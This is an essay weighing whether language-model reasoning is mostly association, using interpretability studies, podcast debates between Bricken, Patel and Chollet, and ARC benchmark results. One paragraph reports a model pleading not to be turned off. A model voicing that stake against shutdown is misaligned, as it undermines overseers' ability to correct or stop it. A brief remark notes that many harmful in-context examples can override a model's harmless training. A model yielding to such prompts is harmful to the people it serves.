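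Models chain links in the prompt more easily than links stored in their weights. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the possible facts and repeated the problem, it got every two- and three-step question right. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tended to guess at random once the prompt contained distracting premises. A small transformer they trained also guessed at first, then abruptly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100% accuracy.

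Writing out the steps gets around most of these difficulties. Once a model has written "Hay", the word becomes input that every layer can use. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass through the model. Bricken's 2024 sketch of Holmes put the whole chain of associations inside one pass, whereas models now do much of their chaining in writing.

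### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Planning seems to require more than chained recall, because a future goal has to shape what the planner does now. Lindsey and colleagues found a small example in poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and pick a rhyme at the end.

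These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Some of the couplets made less sense as a result, such as one about a bot that "tried to be helpful and green". In the poem about the carrot, changing the features worked only at the line break, which is good evidence that the model chose the final word there.

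An associationist can explain how the candidate rhymes arise, since the sound of "grab it" calls up "rabbit" and "habit". It is harder to describe as recall how the model then holds on to a word it hasn't written yet and chooses words that lead up to it, which is planning in a modest sense. These experiments show no sign that the model compared whole lines or abandoned one that wasn't working. The researchers also found planned-word features in only about half the poems they studied, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

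### Kambhampati's objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models don't plan. In his view, they use approximate retrieval to produce text that resembles a plan, without checking that the plan works. He has proposed pairing the models with external programs that do the checking.

His group's best-known test uses Blocksworld, a simple puzzle about stacking blocks. In one version, the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words but left the logic unchanged. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. Renaming the actions wouldn't affect a program that follows rules, but it would affect one that relies on memory, because the new names no longer resemble anything it has stored.

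Results have improved considerably since then. In 2024, Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, trained through reinforcement learning to reason in writing, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's performance, but less than it had for earlier models. The unqualified claim that language models can't plan is now out of date, though their remaining sensitivity to names suggests that Kambhampati was partly right about how they plan.

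Kambhampati regards models like o1 as a different kind of system from the ones he first criticised, and reinforcement learning may well have added something that retrieval lacked. In 2025, Bricken told Patel that models start to backtrack, giving up on one approach and trying another, when they are trained this way on harder tasks, though he said the ability wasn't yet "generalizing incredibly well". Backtracking is hard to explain as memory alone. A model could recognise a familiar kind of dead end by association, but it still has to keep track of what it has tried and what remains.

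Bricken also has evidence against the cruder charge that models only regurgitate their training data. In one example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could work out where the pieces stood from the model's internal activity, although its training data never showed the board. When they edited this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

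His other example is an Anthropic study that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. As Bricken recalled it, one of the documents that influenced a model's plea not to be turned off described a person dying of dehydration who was determined to survive. He called this a "generalization of motive".

Both examples are strong evidence against rote memory but weaker evidence against association. The second fits association well, because a memory with abstract keys would treat a desperate traveller as relevant to a chatbot's plea. The Othello board is more ambiguous. A model could work it out from many small learned links about which pieces flip when, but the result is a representation of the current position that the model can use, and few people would call that a memory.

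### Whether anything could refute the claim

Every finding so far can be explained as association, which might mean that the view is right or that no finding could contradict it. This worried Patel, who said there wasn't "even an alternative formulation" of what might be happening inside these models. Bricken replied that other hypotheses exist, but that he had worked on this one for years and was less sympathetic to the others.

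Bricken's definitions don't help much. He described a feature as a direction in the model's activity that has causal influence, then joked, "It's a feature if you call it a feature, it's tautological." When Patel asked whether a bird, love and a complicated proof held in mind could all be features, Bricken said yes, because each is a discrete unit that gets its meaning from its connections to others. So broad a definition may explain why he found the question of alternatives "almost too slippery".

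Most of the findings he said would count against him concern features. Besides the failed marriage feature, he mentioned that a model might represent things on a continuous surface, with no separate points to label. That would be a serious problem for his research methods, but not for association, because a memory can search continuous keys.

A narrower version of the claim would be easier to test, namely that models reason only by retrieving learned links, with each result shaping the next query, and have no machinery that applies a rule regardless of content. If that were true, swapping a middle link should change the answer, a result in the wrong format should break the chain, and disguising familiar names should hurt performance. All three happen. But the induction head applies a rule regardless of content, so the narrow claim is false as a complete account, even if it describes much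 of what models do. Bricken can keep "association is all you need" by counting the induction head as association, but that would make the claim much harder to refute.

The answer matters in practice for interpretability. Bricken told Patel that if reasoning is made of associations at every level, then even superhuman reasoning should break down into parts that people can understand, much as a chess player should be able to give reasons for a superhuman move. Patel wasn't sure that such a breakdown must exist, or that current methods would find it if it did.

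Even simple parts can be hard to recognise. Bricken's team found three features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One responded to digits and another to letters, but the team didn't understand the third until a colleague realised that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. Researchers also can't simply ask the model how it works. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one and didn't mention the estimate or the lookup table. The researchers had to trace the steps themselves, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

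## Learning new tasks, scale, and the objection that memory is not intelligence

Language models can often learn a task in context, from a few examples in the prompt and with no change to their weights. But if they reason by chaining links they have already learned, they should struggle with a task that calls for new ones. Near the start of the 2024 podcast, before Bricken gave his hot take, Patel asked him how in-context learning works.

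Douglas pointed to research that treats attention as gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the error and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Bricken added that the researchers had tried this with linear regression, and that the model's error fell as the prompt included more examples.

### Gradient descent as a lookup

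In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave small transformers prompts made of pairs, each with an input x and an output y. All the pairs in a prompt followed one linear rule, but the rule differed between prompts, so the model couldn't memorise it in training. It had to infer the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new x.

Suppose a linear model predicts y by multiplying x by weights W, and W starts at zero. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, its prediction for a new x is

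η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where η is the size of the step. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over N examples, so they have η/N in place of η.) The same formula describes a lookup with keys xᵢ, values yᵢ and query x. It compares the query with each key and adds up the values in proportion to the match. This is attention without the softmax, known as linear attention.

With the examples (1,0)→2 and (0,1)→3 and η = 1, the query (1,1) has a match of 1 with each key, so the lookup returns 2 + 3 = 5. This fits the rule "twice the first number plus three times the second", though neither example has the answer 5. Softmax attention on the same keys and values would give each example half the weight and return 2.5. It couldn't return 5 for any query, because a weighted average of 2 and 3 always lies between them.

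One step is enough here only because the two keys don't overlap. With the examples (1,0)→2 and (1,1)→5, which follow the same rule, the formula gives 5 for the query (0,1), but the rule gives 3. Additional, smaller steps bring the answer towards 3, because each step looks up the remaining errors instead of the original outputs. A stack of attention layers can do the same if each layer replaces the examples' values with the remaining errors for the next layer to use.

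When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such problems, it made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Deeper models usually beat the same number of plain gradient descent steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, though Douglas remembered the result as n layers looking like n steps.

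This is good evidence about small models and simple regression, but von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The match was worse with softmax attention. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) goes beyond plain gradient descent to consider a method that also uses the curvature of the error. In 2023, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found that in real language models, the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

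Von Oswald and colleagues said their mechanism "significantly differs" from associative memory. The formulas are the same in the one-step case, so the difference must lie in the later layers, where the model still does a lookup but the values are errors it has just computed.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) go much further than Bricken did and treat training itself as associative memory. On their account, backpropagation teaches a layer to map each input to the error in its prediction. They also treat momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that keeps a running sum of past adjustments, as a memory of those adjustments. They still separate memory from learning, which they define as "the process for acquiring effective and useful memory".

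Their definition of associative memory covers any mapping from keys to values, so almost any trained system would qualify. Their account of what current models lack is more informative. They compare a language model, whose MLP layers never store anything from the prompt, to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

### What the view implies for scale

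If most intelligence is association, a bigger model should be more intelligent partly because it can store more associations. This is an inference from Bricken's interpretation of MLP layers as long-term memory. He didn't make the argument explicitly to Patel, though he did discuss layers, context and meta-learning.

Bricken treats extra layers as a substitute for the brain's loops, but they may not be enough for new tasks. Behrouz and colleagues point out that adding layers doesn't necessarily make a model better at adapting.

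Bricken credited Sherlock Holmes with a very long working memory, and a longer context would give a model the same advantage. Douglas was less sure how much this has to do with reasoning. He compared the difference between models and people to that between planes and birds. A model can hold a whole code base in context, which no person can, but that may not be the key to thinking. Bricken also warned that if a model learns from its prompt, a prompt with a hundred harmful examples could turn a model trained to be harmless into "a totally new model in a way".

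Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, matters most for new tasks. Bricken said a person who starts a new video game or textbook brings skills that help them form the necessary associations much faster. He thought models could do the same, since everything relates to the physical world in some way and some features should therefore be useful almost anywhere. Douglas thought the key step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was that the model began to adapt to its context.

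The regression experiment is a small, clear case of meta-learning. Slow training over many rules set the attention weights, including the step size, and with those weights the model then learned each new rule in one pass. But the model had learned to learn only linear rules. When von Oswald and colleagues tested it on inputs much larger than those in training, its error rose quickly. A general learner would need something that transfers much further, and Bricken's remark about the physical world is more a reason to hope for that than evidence of it.

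Longer chains also need more reliable links. Douglas made this point about AI agents. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps in a row, but one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 90% chance. Applying this to chains of associations is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same, so a small improvement in each link could look like a sudden gain in reasoning.

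### Whether superintelligence would be less worrying

Patel asked Bricken whether people should worry less about superintelligence if intelligence is entirely association. In that case, an AI could not be a "Sherlock Holmes++" who sees one frame of the world and works out all the laws of physics. It would have to find associations, as people do.

Bricken called this "a very legitimate response" and agreed that AIs would still need to learn associations. He worried about human-level general intelligence in silicon because anyone who had it could immediately make hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies wouldn't need sleep, could have very long contexts, and might start to improve themselves.

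Patel replied that if intelligence is association, self-improvement only means getting better at association. Bricken answered with meta-learning, arguing that a system that forms associations faster will also learn faster. That is a reasonable answer, because a system that only gets better at association could still improve a great deal. But most of Bricken's worry doesn't depend on his view of intelligence, because a hundred thousand tireless copies of a good researcher would matter just as much if the researcher reasoned by formal logic.

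His view puts some limit on the more extreme scenarios, because a system that has to learn its associations needs data, and some data only come from experiments, which take time. When Patel asked soon afterwards whether automating much of his engineering work would cause an intelligence explosion, Bricken said no. He said it would accelerate research, but added that "these things compound".

### Chollet's opposing case

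Patel interviewed François Chollet, then a Google researcher and the creator of the Keras software library, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. Chollet argued that people who expect scaling to produce general intelligence are "confusing skill and intelligence". He described skill as being good at particular tasks, and said a large enough memory can supply any amount of it if someone can describe the tasks in advance. He described intelligence as the ability to master a new task quickly from very little data. He thought that making a model bigger increases its skill but not its intelligence.

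He cares about the distinction because the world keeps changing. If it didn't, evolution could have written all our behaviour into our genes, as he thinks it has for many insects. No training set covers everything that will come up, because the number of possible tasks is unlimited. He quoted the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that "intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do".

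Chollet then distinguished two things that people call reasoning. One is fetching a stored program. Asked how many of 30 students are left after taking away a fifth, a third and a tenth of them, a model can find a template for fraction problems, put in the numbers and get 11. The other is synthesising a program, which means building a new procedure out of pieces of old ones when no stored procedure fits. He thought language models did almost entirely the first. As evidence, he cited the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could solve it when the shift was a common one, such as three or five, but failed when it was nine. The same general procedure works for any shift, so a model that had it would find nine no harder than three.

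Chollet attributed this to a neural network being a curve fitted to data, which generalises only near that data. Program search instead tries combinations of basic operations until one reproduces all the examples. It may need only one or two examples, but the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. With 20 operations, there are 3.2 million possible five-step programs and about 10 trillion ten-step ones. He wanted to combine the two approaches in a search program that uses neural networks to suggest which candidates to try.

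Chollet summed up his position when Patel pointed out that people need training too, which is why they spend years at school. "We have a memory, but we are not a memory," Chollet said. He had already conceded that reasoning needs memory to supply the pieces it builds from. He also said that people never do pure reasoning, and that even someone proving a theorem relies on the shape of proofs they have seen before.

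None of this was aimed at Bricken, but later in the interview Patel named Bricken and put his hypothesis to Chollet. He asked whether the brain, being made of synapses, must also work by querying the right circuit. "You are, yeah," Chollet said. "It's a matter of degree." He thinks a memory that generalises only locally won't adapt well, and that a general intelligence also needs to search "to quite some depth".

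Bricken and Chollet disagree less than it seems, since both think memory is essential and that a mind combines stored pieces. Their main disagreement is over whether associations can also carry out a search. A search has to test each candidate against the examples and reject the ones that fail, which a lookup alone doesn't do. I think Chollet has the stronger argument about simple memories. His claim that a frozen model learns nothing on the fly is weaker, because the models in the regression experiment did learn on the fly, though only simple rules.

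Chollet's view is hard to refute for a similar reason to Bricken's. If any success can count as retrieval from a large enough memory, then no success can be evidence against it. Patel complained that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorized algebra". Chollet accepted that models generalise to some degree, since they have to compress what they learn into reusable parts.

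### A language learned from a grammar book

Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model began to translate it. Bricken and Douglas saw this as learning from context. Douglas told Patel that the model couldn't translate the language at all without the material, and Bricken thought the language was obscure enough not to be in the training data.

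When Patel raised it in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Chollet said he would assume the model was reusing a suitable template from its vast training data. Both accounts could be true, because knowing how grammars generally work would help anyone learn a new one. But Chollet's account is hard to test unless someone specifies the template. Patel noted that he couldn't have picked up Spanish from a dictionary that way.

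Douglas overstated the result when he said the model had learned the language better than a human expert could in a couple of months. Google reported that the model translated into the language about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and their translations, rather than its explanations of grammar. This fits Bricken's view fairly well, because an associative memory can use pairs of sentences. It gives less support to the idea that the model read the rules and applied them.

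### The ARC record

Chollet had designed a test to separate the two kinds of reasoning. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

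Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. In December 2024, six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles, so it hadn't come to the format cold. Later versions of the test started the race again:

| Test | System | Date | Score |
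|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

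The o3 score is from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced puzzles that combine several rules. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Small systems also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the public competition, where entries must run offline, reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% a year earlier.

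ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test scores each completed level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, with a small allowance for using fewer actions than people. The official test stops a model at five times the human number, so a model that finished every level right at that limit would score 4%. The scores below 1% in March therefore mean that models were finishing hardly any levels.

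### What changed between the scores

A larger store of knowledge can't account for most of this. Before o3, one of the best ARC systems was a tiny language model by Jack Cole that scored about 35%. It had trained on millions of generated puzzles, but it also adjusted its weights on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. Chollet said it would get 1% or 2% without that step. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rise in the best competition score that year, from 33% to 55.5%, to such test-time training and to program search guided by neural networks.

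Developers then trained models such as o3 to reason in writing before answering. The foundation says that models without this ability still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the best systems of 2025 as running refinement loops, in which they propose a solution, check it and try again. This is close to the search Chollet had asked for, although he had expected a separate program outside the language model to do the searching, whereas reasoning models learned to do it through training.

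Practice probably helped too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, used ARC's own numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation suspects that developers have trained their models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the models have less need to adapt to new ones. Chollet described this loophole in 2024, when he said that with enough scale "you can always cheat". Practice is a less convincing explanation for ARC-AGI-3, whose designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

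Both sides can cite the results for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. The adapted setup raised the model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. With the reasoning setting at "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, against 35.2% in the standard one, though it could presumably still work things out in its visible replies. The improvement strongly supports Bricken's view, since he gave Holmes a long working memory that Holmes could keep querying.

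Chollet's side can point to what the model wrote. Astra recorded each game's objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. When another setup let it run code, it literally synthesised programs, writing them for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" for his long campaign for symbolic models of the world, but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust the ability is.

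There is also evidence that search can do some of this without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. So search added something the neural system lacked, at least at that size.

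The scores refute the strong claim that language models can only retrieve what they have memorized. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in games it hadn't seen, which is the kind of learning efficiency Chollet said was missing. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The scores still don't show that retrieval alone was enough, because the systems that succeeded also had training in reasoning, a record of their own work and many chances to correct themselves.

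Chollet has partly changed his view since 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, now credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", but maintains that their reasoning depends on domain knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't. In September 2026 he said he had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that it had taken half that. In an analysis he reviewed, ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call it artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody can describe a solution in advance.
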